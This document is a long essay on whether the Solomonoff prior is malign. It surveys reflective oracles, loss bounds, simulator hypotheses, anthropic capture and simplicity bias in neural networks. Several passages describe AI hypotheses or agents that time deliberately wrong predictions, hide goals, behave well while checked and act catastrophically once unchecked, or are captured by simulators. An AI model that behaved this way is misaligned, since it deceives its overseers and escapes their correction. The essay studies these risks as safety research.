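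A perturbation problem is regular if a tiny departure from the ideal case changes the answer by a tiny amount, and singular if any departure, however small, changes the answer qualitatively. For example, when air flows round a wing, the slow layer next to the surface is extremely thin, but a calculation that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

Self-reference might make the malign-prior argument singular. If simulators had the exact prior, the prior inside their world would be the same as the one outside, leaving only one prior to study. If they have an approximation, the people they simulate may have to use a cruder one, and the people simulated in turn a cruder one still. The outcome at the top level depends on the whole series, and nostalgebraist didn't know whether the series converges.

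The defender's counterexample was a chess program. To choose a move, the program has to consider how its opponent will consider the program's replies, and so on. It can play well even if it treats the moves deep in this sequence as random. A similar method usually finds good strategies for games in which both players move at once, where the players' reasoning about each other never ends.

Which of them is right depends on how much error each level passes on to the next. If each level introduces an error of 1 per cent and passes on a fraction r of the error from the level below, the total at the top is 1/(1 − r) per cent. That is about 1.1 per cent if r is a tenth and 10 per cent if r is nine-tenths. If r is 1, the total keeps growing and reaches 100 per cent after a hundred levels. In chess, r seems to be well below 1, but nobody has estimated it for simulators. The defender thought the problem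 was probably not singular, but was not extremely confident of this.

### Reflective oracles

Some mathematics exists for predictors that contain one another. In rock-paper-scissors, if your opponent knows you will play rock, they play paper. If you know that, you play scissors, so no definite prediction of your moves can be right once both of you know it. But if you both choose each move with probability 1/3, each of you can know the other's probabilities and have no reason to change. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

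*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the same idea to programs. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions that programs couldn't answer alone. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?", even when the program consults the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

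A rock-paper-scissors player can ask the oracle which of two moves has the higher expected payoff, and then compare the better one with the third. At the equilibrium all three moves are equally good, so the oracle can answer randomly, and its answers determine the player's move. The oracle also answers randomly when a program asks what it will print and then prints the opposite. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that every reflective oracle must answer such a program yes half the time and no half the time.

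Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist and suggest using one to build a version of Solomonoff induction that could predict a world containing the predictor itself. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) develops this version and explains why ordinary oracles aren't enough. If you give every program an ordinary oracle, the best predictor for those programs makes forecasts that they can't compute, even with the oracle. A stronger oracle would let them compute those forecasts, but the best predictor for programs with the stronger oracle would again make forecasts that those programs couldn't compute. In the exchange with the defender, nostalgebraist had raised the related difficulty that if programs could use the Solomonoff prior, the prior over those programs would be a different one. With a reflective oracle, programs can compute the best predictor's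 forecasts to any desired accuracy using that same oracle, so hypotheses can use those forecasts.

Kusum proves that if a hypothesis takes k bits to describe in terms of the predictor's forecasts, it can never gain more than k bits, plus a constant, on the predictor. Suppose a hypothesis copies the predictor's forecasts until a chosen moment and then predicts one particular outcome with certainty. If its description and the constant total 30 bits, the predictor must give that outcome a probability of at least about one in a billion. Self-reference therefore doesn't exclude hypotheses that behave like malign ones. But a probability of one in a billion doesn't give such a hypothesis control over the predictor, and the theorem doesn't show that any civilisation would do better.

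Nobody can build a reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate some of them as closely as you like. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an agent based on such an oracle therefore has an algorithm whose answers improve the longer it runs. However, the program cannot determine how close its approximation is at any point. The Solomonoff prior can be approximated in the same limited way, which nostalgebraist thought was of little use to anyone who had to act at a particular time.

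Christiano suspected that replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective version would leave the malign-prior problem unchanged. He also thought that a creature in a computable world would have similar trouble if it used mathematics to estimate features of the universal prior.

### Noise or information

A sceptical commenter argued that simulators in such a model could send only random noise. Simulators who can see a forecast of their own message can send the opposite message, and the oracle stays consistent by making the forecast random. If the simulators instead send the message that was forecast, many forecasts are consistent, and the theory doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

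The defender replied that a message can carry information even if the oracle has a choice. If only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, learning which two provides 99 bits. Two people who want to choose the same meeting place depend on each other's choices, but that doesn't make their behaviour random. The sceptic accepted this point and asked for a formal model.

Much depends on how the simulators respond to the forecast. Suppose they hold 99.9 per cent of the learner's weight, and the intended hypothesis holds the rest and assigns probability 1 to the next bit being 0.

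| What the simulators write | Consistent forecasts of a 1 |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 99.9% |
| Whichever bit the learner thinks less likely | 50% |
| Whichever bit the learner thinks more likely | 0%, 50% or 99.9% |

The noise objection seems too strong as a general claim, because only simulators who try to contradict the learner are limited to producing noise. Simulators who want the learner to expect a 1 can write 1 whatever it forecasts, and no paradox arises.

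Self-reference could still cause problems earlier, while simulators are trying to match the learner's data. For example, if drivers avoid roads where a learner predicts traffic jams, its forecasts change the traffic its camera records. Simulators may be able to handle this by assuming that the learner predicts accurately, which will be true as long as both they and the intended hypothesis predict accurately. They would still need to know enough about the drivers.

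### What a formal model would have to show

One commenter thought the argument was more underspecified than wrong, since it leaves out how anyone has access to an uncomputable prior, or what approximation they use. To build a formal model, one would have to choose a learner and show that its prior, including any penalty for running time, gives the simulators' program enough weight.

It would also have to show that simulators with limited computing power can predict the learner's data closely enough. If they start 40 bits ahead of a flawless intended hypothesis and lose a thousandth of a bit on each observation, their lead lasts for 40,000 observations. Showing that they can predict this accurately requires a limit on how errors grow from one level of simulation to the next, which is the unresolved question about perturbation.

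Finally, the model would have to specify which forecast the learner makes when several are consistent. Wyeth and colleagues give all their players the same oracle, so the players agree on one solution. Simulators and learners in separate worlds have no obvious way to share an oracle. Wyeth also noted, in the post about his change of mind, that computable worlds have no oracle for the universal prior, so rival groups of simulators may struggle to reason about each other. The sceptical commenter expected that any model in which the messages got through would need "heroic assumptions" with little relation to real life.

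### Simulators who could be victims themselves

In a later exchange, nostalgebraist questioned why anyone would want to be a simulator. If everyone lives in some program and uses an approximation of the Solomonoff prior to work out which one, then would-be simulators do too, and the same manipulation could fool them. By manipulating others, they would be using resources to make reality more confusing for people like themselves.

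If civilisations reason alike, one that decides to manipulate others can expect them to do the same to it. They would all be better off if nobody did so, and each can work this out. Xu described civilisations that refuse to use the prior because it is malign, but nostalgebraist argues that they can keep using it because nobody has a reason to corrupt it.

One civilisation might try to cheat while the rest hold back. It gains nothing if learners reason only about what civilisations do in general, because no learner will notice a single exception. A learner that ran the cheater's program would notice, but then the simulators would again have to predict that learner despite the slowdown.

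The commenter who had proposed the pyramid example answered that the simulators and their target needn't be alike. The target might be a naive system that finds the most probable world and acts on it without checking whether someone in that world is trying to manipulate it. Simulators who don't rely on such systems themselves aren't vulnerable to this manipulation. The commenter agreed that nobody may actually be interfering with the prior, but thought this might be because sensible designers don't use it unchecked. If some worlds are full of powerful but naive agents, simulators could still exploit them.

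Restraint would also have to be nearly universal, because simulators with a large lead can keep it even if very few civilisations take part.

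## The reply that enough data removes the simulators' influence

Simulators can keep a large lead only while their predictions are right. When they deviate and the data prove them wrong, the learner moves weight from their program to the intended hypothesis. The guarantee on total loss limits how much error the learner can make before the simulators lose their influence. John Wentworth thinks this limit should make people suspicious of the malign-prior argument.

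### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the intended hypothesis is a 1,000-bit program that predicts a camera's data perfectly. It starts with weight 2^(−1000), so the guarantee limits the learner's total log loss to 1,000 bits.

The three-step proof uses w for the intended hypothesis's starting weight, μ(x) for the probability that hypothesis gives to the data x, and M(x) for the probability the learner gives to x.

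1. M(x) is a sum over all hypotheses. One term is w·μ(x) and none is negative, so M(x) ≥ w·μ(x).
2. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w).
3. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so minus its logarithm is the total of the losses on those bits. The learner's total loss is therefore at most the intended hypothesis's loss plus log₂(1/w), which is 1,000 bits here.

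Sterkenburg gives this result for every possible string, typical or not. For worlds that are partly random, Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves a related result about averages. The squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones have a finite expected total, even over an endless run. For a world with no randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit on the total probability the learner assigns to wrong bits. If a 1,000-bit program generates the world's data, that limit is about 693.

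The guarantee also follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the intended hypothesis a current weight of w·μ(x)/M(x). The learner's extra loss therefore equals the number of bits by which that weight has grown. The weight starts at 2^(−1000) and can't exceed 1, so the extra loss is at most 1,000 bits. Once the weight reaches a thousandth of the total, the extra loss can increase by only about 10 more bits.

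### Wentworth's argument

Xu argued that simulators will specialise in the worlds they want to influence. Wentworth replied that specialising doesn't help them, because the guarantee holds in each computable world separately. He wrote that with unlimited data, the simulators have "zero degrees of freedom to use for influence".

He concluded that designers could remove the problem by training the learner on enough data before using it. But they wouldn't know how much was enough, because that depends on a constant that no algorithm can compute.

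The guarantee also assumes that some program can compute the world. The Solomonoff learner is uncomputable, so the guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains one and reacts to its predictions. In Wentworth's extreme case, someone runs a copy of the learner, sees which outcome it predicts and brings about a different one. The learner is then wrong every time, and a program that guesses at random does better. In milder cases, people make a prediction come true by acting on it. The guarantee fails too for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions using Solomonoff induction, because its actions change the data it will see.

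Someone in the learner's world could help the simulators gain weight. In another discussion, Wentworth imagined a person who wants to manipulate an AI and makes a deal with simulators through acausal trade. The person puts a specific string into the AI's data, the simulators predict it perfectly, and in return they manipulate the AI as the person wishes. If the string is 50 bits long and the intended hypothesis can only treat it as coin flips, the simulators gain 50 bits over that hypothesis.

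Wentworth concluded that malignity depends on the learner's surroundings as well as its prior. He didn't conclude that real learners are safe, since people do react to predictions. Solomonoff induction already fails when people react to its predictions, even without simulators, so he expected a better theory of learners that are part of the world they predict to solve the malign-prior problem too.

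### Why one error may be enough

Christiano answered that simulators need only an important decision on which feedback is missing or late, not a world that reacts. The guarantee limits only the total loss, so they can deviate on that decision. The following table shows how many errors a total loss of 1,000 bits allows if the intended hypothesis predicts everything with certainty.

| Probability the learner gave to what happened | Loss per error | Errors allowed |
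|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| About one in a thousand | 10 bits | 100 |
| About one in a million | 20 bits | 50 |
| About one in 10^30 | 100 bits | 10 |

The learner could make a hundred 10-bit errors without violating the theorem, and simulators may need only one.

More data doesn't necessarily reduce this risk. Suppose that after a year only two hypotheses are left, and the malign one leads the intended one by 10 bits. Both predict ordinary data perfectly, so another century of it leaves the lead unchanged. At the decision the simulators care about, the malign hypothesis assigns zero probability to the true outcome, so the learner assigns it only about one in a thousand. The learner then loses 10 bits and the malign hypothesis loses all its weight, as the theorem requires, but someone has already acted on the wrong prediction.

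The learner would make a hundred such errors only in an extreme case, where the simulators start with nearly all the prior's weight and deviate in many separate groups. With the 300-bit lead in Christiano's earlier illustration, and no other rivals left, the learner could make at most about 30 errors.

In this example, a program computes the world and nothing in the world reacts to the learner. So Wentworth's claim that malignity needs a special environment seems too strong, unless a lack of timely feedback counts as special.

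### What kind of feedback would help

Having no feedback at all is worse than it looks in the table. If nobody records the outcome, the error never enters the data, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The simulators lose no weight and can mislead the learner again the next day. If the feedback is late, they lose weight only when it arrives. A learner that answers 1,000 questions a day and gets its first correction after a year could give 365,000 bad answers in the meantime.

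Wentworth thought that Christiano's focus on feedback got closer to the core problem than his own explanation had. In his view, the designers need to be able to tell which decision is right, but the feedback doesn't have to come while the learner is in use. If they can judge every class of problem that simulators might recognise, they can include such problems in the training data. Simulators would then have to answer honestly or lose their weight before anyone relied on the learner. The designers can't create this training data for a class of decisions they can't judge.

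The reply was that designers must also find the inputs on which simulators would deviate. They could search for these inputs in advance through adversarial training, which trains the system on inputs chosen to make it fail. If no mistake would be catastrophic, they could instead wait for mistakes and correct them. If they can do neither, the learner may fail disastrously the first time it receives such an input, even if any of its designers could have given the right answer. More realistically, many systems might receive such inputs at about the same time.

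Wentworth and Christiano therefore agree that the designers need correct answers for the inputs where simulators would deviate. A deferring learner could get those answers before it acts, as long as it still consults the intended hypothesis.

Large amounts of training reduce errors on average. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains that if the total loss is finite, the loss still to come must eventually be small, although this holds only for most histories. Designers could use this average if the simulators couldn't tell which decision mattered. Suppose the designers hide one real decision at random among a million practice ones and give the learner the right answer after each. At most 100 of its predictions can be 10-bit errors, so the chance that the real decision is one of them is at most about one in 10,000. This protection disappears if the simulators can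 distinguish the real decision from practice, because they can then save their deviation for it.

### Learners with limits on length and running time

A similar dispute arose in 2025 in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The commenter who preferred a learner with fixed limits on program length and running time argued that such a learner keeps a version of the guarantee. Its total loss exceeds that of any K-bit program within those limits by at most about K bits.

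This works even though the learner gives equal weight to all programs of length N, because there are 2^(N−K) ways to fill the remaining bits after a K-bit program. If N is 10,000, a 1,000-bit program appears in 2^9000 versions, which together hold 2^(−1000) of the weight. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The programs need to output probabilities, because otherwise one unexpected bit could eliminate every program on the finite list. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives error bounds for such a learner as a step towards a bound for neural networks.

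A second commenter asked how anyone could know that the limited learner would generalise well and have no goals of its own. The first commenter pointed to the error bound, and the second replied that programs with goals can also predict very well on average, so they can stay well below the bound and "time their deliberately-incorrect predictions carefully". They could also lie about the results of actions the learner is unlikely to choose, since nobody would check. The second commenter offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why error bounds exclude such programs, but nobody in the exchange gave an explanation. The 1,000-bit example suggests that the bounds can't exclude them without a further assumption about feedback.

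The two also disagreed about which program would end up with the most weight. The second commenter thought it might be another learning program with a better prior. The first objected that running one program inside another is almost never the shortest way to write the inner one. The second replied that a moderately complex world can easily take more bits to describe than many learning programs.

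Suppose the most direct description of a world takes 5,000 bits. A 300-bit learning program with a more suitable prior might lose only 2,000 bits while learning about that world. Its total would be 2,300 bits, which is 2,700 fewer than the direct description. Whether it then predicted honestly would depend on what kind of program it was.

The exchange also included a warning that the bound assumes programs only print predictions, while a program on a physical computer might try to manipulate the hardware that runs it.

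### How long simulators can wait

Data can also reduce the influence of simulators who never make a visible mistake. Their hypothesis must specify when they will intervene and, as Wyeth argued, moments with short descriptions grow rarer as data accumulates. There are only about 2,000 descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, and about two million of 20 bits or fewer.

More data reduces the simulators' influence slowly. It takes about 30 bits to pick out an arbitrary observation from the first billion, and about 40 bits from the first trillion. If simulators led by 40 bits before counting these bits, they would lose their lead at a typical moment only after about a trillion observations. At one observation per second, that would take nearly 32,000 years.

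Wei Dai had suggested that simulators could avoid the decline by stopping each simulation soon after its intervention and using the computer for a new one, starting from a history in which nobody had intervened. Dai thought the simulations' combined weight would then stay constant relative to the real world's. Wyeth answered that a complete hypothesis still has to specify the moment of intervention. This seems right for arbitrary moments, since the simulators have a limited amount of weight to divide among a growing number of them.

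Unlike routine predictions, many important decisions have short descriptions no matter how late they come. For example, the description "the first time the learner controls a power grid" is equally short whether this happens after a day or a century. Wyeth's argument is therefore stronger for routine predictions than for the decisions that simulators would most want to influence.

### What approximations lose

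Sven Neth's dilemma concerns learners that people could run. Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine by saying that different versions almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the objection that it is uncomputable by saying that people can use an approximation. Neth argues that they can't rely on both replies, because computable approximations need not come to agree.

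The reason comes from a 1963 proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that every computable predictor fails to learn some pattern. The proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor assigns lower probability, the same method that rules out a fast way to compute speed priors. Two approximations may fail on different patterns, so one may assign zero probability from the start to a pattern that the other still allows. Their disagreement could last forever, and could even grow as they receive more of the same data.

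Neth's result means that designers can't assume enough data will settle a disagreement between two sensible approximations, including one about whether simulators are producing the data. It doesn't show that two such approximations would disagree about real data. As Sterkenburg points out, any computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made Solomonoff's method attractive. The learner with limits on program length and running time still has its error bound, but only relative to programs within those limits, so the bound guarantees little if none of them predicts the world well.

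An approximation can also be nearly perfect on average and still predict badly in a particular world. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose total loss, averaged over worlds by prior weight, is at most η bits above the ideal learner's. They prove that the average squared error rises by at most about 0.7η, but that the error in a single world can grow in proportion to η·2^K, where K is the length of that world's shortest program.

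Their proof shows how the errors can be concentrated. Suppose the ideal learner gives an opening string a probability of one in a billion, and the predictor replaces the million predictions after it with coin flips. This adds at most a thousandth of a bit to the average loss because the opening is so rare. But in a world that begins with that string, the predictor guesses at random a million times. If η is a thousandth of a bit and the world takes 1,000 bits to describe, the upper limit on the predictor's extra loss rises from 1,000 bits to about 10^298 bits.

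## Whether the problem reaches bounded and neural learners

Every learner people build has limited time and memory, and most of today's AI systems are neural networks that nobody designed to approximate Solomonoff induction. A robot could only approximate Solomonoff induction, and Wyeth writes that the malign-prior argument "may or may not apply" to an approximation.

A Solomonoff learner runs the simulators' program and reads their message, which no real computer could do. In the earlier comparison of speed penalties, the malign program ran for 2^150 steps. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about three billion times the age of the universe to run that many. If simulators can influence a real learner at all, the learner must predict their behavior without running their program.

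### Steiner's two totals

When Charlie Steiner began his post calling the problem "not a big deal", he expected to show that the Solomonoff prior isn't malign. He initially thought that the few simple worlds able to send such messages couldn't cover the far larger number of complicated worlds they might want to influence. After estimating the lengths, he was about 85 per cent confident that the prior is malign.

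Steiner considered a person who receives ten million bits of sensory data a second for 80 years, or about 10^16 bits. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, so describing it directly would take far more bits than the data themselves. The shortest physical hypothesis therefore simulates the whole universe and points to one observer in it. Steiner guessed that describing the universe might take a few hundred bits, and describing the design of a simple computer under a few thousand. Most of the bits would be needed to pick out one computer from all the similar ones.

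Simulators look only for users of the Solomonoff prior, so they can skip most of that last item if there are hardly any such users. The following invented figures illustrate the comparison.

| Part of the program | Physical hypothesis | Simulators, if one computer uses the prior | Simulators, if every similar computer uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world it runs | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Rule for reading the data | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
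| Our universe, as a target | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| This computer among similar ones | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total in bits | 7,300 | 2,600 | 7,600 |

The simulators lead by 4,700 bits when the prior has one user and trail by 300 bits when everyone uses it. Steiner adds that the first person to use the prior for a decision that affects the rest of the universe is easy to describe, and so remains a good target no matter how many people use it later.

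Steiner still concluded that this doesn't matter for AI safety. Nobody has a machine that can run the simulators, so nobody acts on their messages, and a network of fixed size ignores hypotheses it can't simulate. A system could try to deduce the messages instead, but Steiner thought this would be very hard, because the long-term effect of a single bit is usually unclear without simulating the simulators as they simulate us.

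A commenter asked whether an AI that expects simple things could guess what the simulators would do. Steiner replied that we live in a simple universe too, and our desires aren't simple. He allowed for some exceptions, though. For example, if a bomb would destroy the universe whenever the predictor printed a 1, the simulators would probably avoid printing a 1. This exception may matter more than Steiner's reply suggests, because simulators would care most about decisions with large and obvious consequences.

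### A learner weaker than its own hypotheses

Christiano thinks simulators are unlikely to matter in realistic cases because a learner they could control would be badly designed. Suppose a learner can run a trillion steps for each prediction, and one of its hypotheses uses a billion steps and predicts better than all the others combined. The learner is using 99.9 per cent of its computing power on inferior methods. Its builders would want to correct that even if they had never heard of simulators, since a competitor could get better predictions with a thousandth of the computation.

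Deleting the hypothesis would only leave the learner further behind.

Kosoy objected that a learner can reason about the simulators instead of running them, which avoids the obvious waste. Christiano agreed that this was less pathological, but it still seemed to him a bad way to learn about the world. If the simulators have worked out something useful, a good learner should learn the same thing and apply it directly, without relying on a theory of what the simulators think.

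His argument gives builders a reason to avoid learners of this kind, but it doesn't show that builders have done so. Christiano himself thinks that neural networks start with the wrong prior.

### When a network learns a better prior

Christiano says that neural networks have the wrong prior, meaning that their initial bias towards some patterns doesn't match what people believe about the world. Networks therefore need more data than they should, and they generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse. Christiano suspects that the mismatch also creates a safety problem.

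A learner can reach a belief directly, through a hypothesis that describes the world, or indirectly, through a hypothesis that contains another learner with a better prior. Christiano expects indirect hypotheses to receive more weight on realistic data, because an intelligent agent can improve on a random choice of programs before it sees any evidence. For example, it can ignore worlds that don't explain why it exists and worlds where nothing it does matters. That excludes the overwhelming majority of programs and leaves more weight for the real world. If the agent takes few bits to describe compared with the data, the learner will probably find the agent first and learn about the world through it.

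He makes the same argument about systems that answer informal questions in ordinary language. The simplest system that gives good answers may be an agent that reasons about how people use words. Many goals would lead such an agent to answer well while people can check its answers, and some of those goals might lead it to do something catastrophic once people can't check them.

A less dramatic danger is that the agent generalises well on simple questions and badly on the ones people most need answered. AI systems that pursue simple goals might never need answers to those harder questions, so they would have an advantage over systems that try to help people.

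This resembles the malign-prior argument, but it involves no agents outside the network. Steiner thinks the resemblance is misleading. In the Solomonoff prior, agents appear because a program has simulated a world for long enough to produce them, and they have influence because their world has enough computing power to simulate others. In a network, an agent would appear because agency is useful for the task. Hubinger's argument that a minimal circuit can contain a misaligned search is about this second kind of agent. Finding a network with a hidden goal would support Christiano's concern about priors but would not be evidence of simulators.

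Christiano's preferred remedy is to give the learner a prior so good that no agent inside it could predictably do better. He accepts that a neural network's prior will never be ideal, because the network relies on many layers of approximation, and asks only that the prior be as good as the network's computing power allows. He thought this plausible enough to be "plan A", but said it was unclear how serious the problem is in practice.

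The remedy also assumes that people's considered beliefs would give simulators little influence. When a reader asked about this, Christiano said that most people like us are in simulations by a simple count, but he thought the answer was unclear under a more realistic weighting.

### Reasoning about simulators without running them

Kosoy objects to treating the attack as a quirk of Solomonoff induction. In her fable, seven wizards summon a godlike being to repair a weakness in their world before monsters break through. Without ever running another universe, the being tries to explain why it woke up as itself by using what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the resulting civilisations tend to want.

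The being can't predict any of those universes in detail, but it can estimate averages. It concludes that many civilisations would simulate someone in its position and store the simulation where a short rule could find it. It thinks they would do this so that the being would decide it was in a simulation. It then tries to please those civilisations instead of the wizards. In an alternative ending, it predicts how the simulators will alter the world.

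According to Kosoy, the attack requires a learner with a bias towards simple explanations, Cartesian hypotheses and enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology. She thinks any powerful learner needs the simplicity bias, including one that uses a speed prior or a neural network. A defence that relies on the learner being too weak to work out metacosmology is dangerous, because it would fail as learners improved. She therefore thinks a robust defence probably has to give up Cartesian hypotheses, as her physicalist theory does.

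Penalties on computing time are much weaker against a hypothesis that can reason abstractly about a universe instead of simulating it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a hypothesis that aliens keep the Earth in a zoo. This hypothesis can avoid a speed prior's penalty for simulating the large universe around the zoo if it can reason abstractly about the probability that the Earth is in a zoo. With a logarithmic penalty, replacing a simulation of 2^150 steps with 2^40 steps of reasoning would reduce the penalty by 110 bits.

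An early commenter thought the problem would arise in most realistic designs for the same reason. The world is much more complicated than any AI in it, so an AI can't copy the world and must reason about it abstractly. If it has good reason to think a powerful alien mind wants to simulate it, it should take that possibility seriously, as a rational person would. The commenter's example was an AI that learns what people value by watching what they do. The alien might convince the AI that a human it was watching was really a "muman", a creature that looks human but has the alien's values.

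Kosoy's argument is informal, and she left a formal analysis for later. That analysis would have to cover a learner whose hypotheses are too large for it to compute. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by assuming unlimited computing power.

Steiner and Kosoy disagree mainly about how much a learner could find out by reasoning. Suppose a learner is 90 per cent sure that it is in a simulation whose owners will choose the next outcome, A or B, and the intended hypothesis gives A a probability of zero. If the learner has no idea which outcome the simulators prefer, it gives A a probability of 45 per cent. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they prefer A, it gives A 54 per cent, only 9 percentage points more. Most of the error comes from the learner's confidence that it is in a simulation, so the learner would be unreliable even if Steiner is right to doubt that anyone could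 discover the simulators' wishes.

### Why people are not captured

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, told Kosoy that the being's behaviour didn't resemble human reasoning. He was confident that no argument from metacosmology would motivate him to stab his family.

He explained this by how people acquire their motives. People build a model of the world from experience, and they also get many examples of things that are good to do. The lessons of those examples attach to every concept they fit. A summoned being that learned this way would want to help El'Azar, the wizards' leader, but also to help its summoner and save the world. If it decided that El'Azar hadn't summoned it after all, these motives would conflict, and people in such conflicts usually act on the concrete and vivid motive.

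Kosoy's being wants only to help whoever summoned it, so changing its belief about who that is would redirect everything it does. According to Byrnes, training wouldn't normally produce a system like that. A trained network has no fixed component that works out where it is and then obeys whoever seems to be in charge there.

Kosoy replied that beliefs can redirect even concrete motives. In Kosoy's example, Byrnes becomes highly confident that simulators will revive him and his family in heaven if he stabs his family, and send them all to hell if he doesn't. Stabbing them would still feel wrong, but people let surgeons cut into those they love, and some do strange things because they expect a god to reward or punish them.

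Byrnes found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any such argument, because he would always doubt whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about. Kosoy thought he felt this way because nobody knows any metacosmology yet. She thought metacosmology would be more convincing if it explained physical constants, such as the fine-structure constant.

He then asked whether Kosoy would believe the simulators' story if she studied it. If she wouldn't, he saw no reason why an intelligent AI should, especially one with a humanlike prior. If she could invent a theory that resists the attack, the AI might invent it too, or read her work.

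Kosoy's main answer was that the story's plausibility depends on who is considering it, as with the being and the milkmaid. An AI that makes decisions for millions of people could be in the being's position while each of its users is in the milkmaid's, so the AI and a user could reason equally well and reach different conclusions.

She also suggested, much more tentatively, that people may have learned to think about the world from outside, even though this is somewhat less efficient. This might explain why science took so long to develop, and why people resisted the idea that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe.

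The first answer explains why most people don't worry about simulators, but it doesn't show that someone who does worry would obey them. Matolcsi's refusal to bet $100 on being in a simulation reflects only one person's attitude, but it fits Byrnes's view that an abstract belief doesn't automatically control what someone does.

Byrnes suggested training an AI to dislike revising its whole picture of the world in response to arguments about who might be simulating it. The AI would stop and ask for guidance when such a revision seemed attractive for other reasons. He thought this might be good enough for an early system that helps people build better ones. Kosoy could imagine something like this but said it wasn't trivial.

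### Predictors that doubt where their data come from

Byrnes's defence depends on motives, so it offers less protection to a system that only predicts. Such a system doesn't need to want anything from the simulators. If it believes they are about to change the world, it will predict the change, as the being does in Kosoy's alternative ending.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this anthropic capture, and the simulator it describes could be an AI in the predictor's own world. Suppose people ask a predictor what a research team will publish in ten years. The predictor expects that by then a powerful AI will have run a thousand simulations of people asking this question, which they really asked only once. If it counts each occasion equally, it assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to being in a simulation. It then predicts whatever the AI would want people to read.

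This version avoids some of the difficulties in the original argument. The AI shares the predictor's physics and may have records of its training data, so it doesn't have to search through other universes or guess how an unknown machine reads its output. But it needs a reason to spend resources on influencing the answer to a question people asked years earlier, and the predictor must be able to foresee that it will do so.

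Ordinary training does little to remove a predictor's belief that its data come from a simulation, because data without interventions fit a faithful simulation as well as they fit the real world. How much weight the predictor gives this belief depends on the network's initial bias and on how the network generalises.

A network might also never model where its data come from. Someone can learn which words usually follow others in a book without wondering who wrote it. Predicting distant or unusual events probably requires some model of how the data arose, but that model could include journalists and websites without including simulators.

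### How strongly networks prefer simple functions

Researchers have measured the first of Kosoy's conditions, a bias towards simple explanations, in networks small enough to study thoroughly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions.

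The team set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity, K, from how much a standard compression method shortened its list of outputs. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), which resembles the weighting in the Solomonoff prior.

The strength of this bias matters because the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K. Each function's probability falls as about 2^(−K), which cancels that growth, so a random network is about as likely to compute some function of complexity 20 as some function of complexity 100. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as likely as those of complexity 20.

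To test whether the bias explains why networks learn well, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased network learned simple functions much better than the weakly biased one, but both did badly on very complex functions. A similar pattern appeared with standard datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs.

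This is good evidence that small networks are biased towards simple functions before training, and that this bias helps them generalise. It is much weaker evidence about simulators, because the ten-layer network performs about 15,000 multiplications for each input, too few to simulate a civilisation or reason about one. Mingard and colleagues also think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases that training adds.

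Sterkenburg doubts that the prior they measured can stand in for Solomonoff's. One difference is that their compression method looks for repeated patterns, so it would treat a long run of the digits of pi as complex even though a short program can print them. The malign-prior argument depends on short programs like this, which produce complicated output after a very long calculation. So a network could be strongly biased towards repetitive patterns without being biased towards programs that simulate worlds.

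One sceptic who studies how neural networks generalise accepts that they favour simple functions, meaning those whose output changes slowly as the input changes, but sees no reason to think this bias is malign or particularly favours deception. This kind of simplicity has no obvious connection with short programs for whole universes.

### From networks to programs

Bushnaq uses a theorem to connect neural networks to Solomonoff induction. The theorem concerns a learner that initially treats all settings of a network's weights within some range as equally likely, then updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the settings that closely reproduce a good predictor occupy a fraction 2^(−1000) of that range, the learner's total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most 1,000 bits, plus a small tolerance for each observation.

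A function counts as simple if a large share of the weight settings can produce it, just as a hypothesis in the Solomonoff prior counts as simple if its program is short. The bound still holds if the kind of data changes after training, for example when a network trained on outdoor photographs must classify indoor ones. But it limits only the total loss, so it has the same gap as Solomonoff's guarantee.

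Bushnaq also asks whether switching from programs to networks is like switching from one programming language to another. Programs can simulate any network given enough time and memory, so Bushnaq guesses that the comparison roughly holds in that direction. It probably fails in the other direction for some networks, because not every network can simulate a general computer. It might hold for transformers, the networks behind most language models, when they write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq found this harder to prove than expected, and it remains a conjecture.

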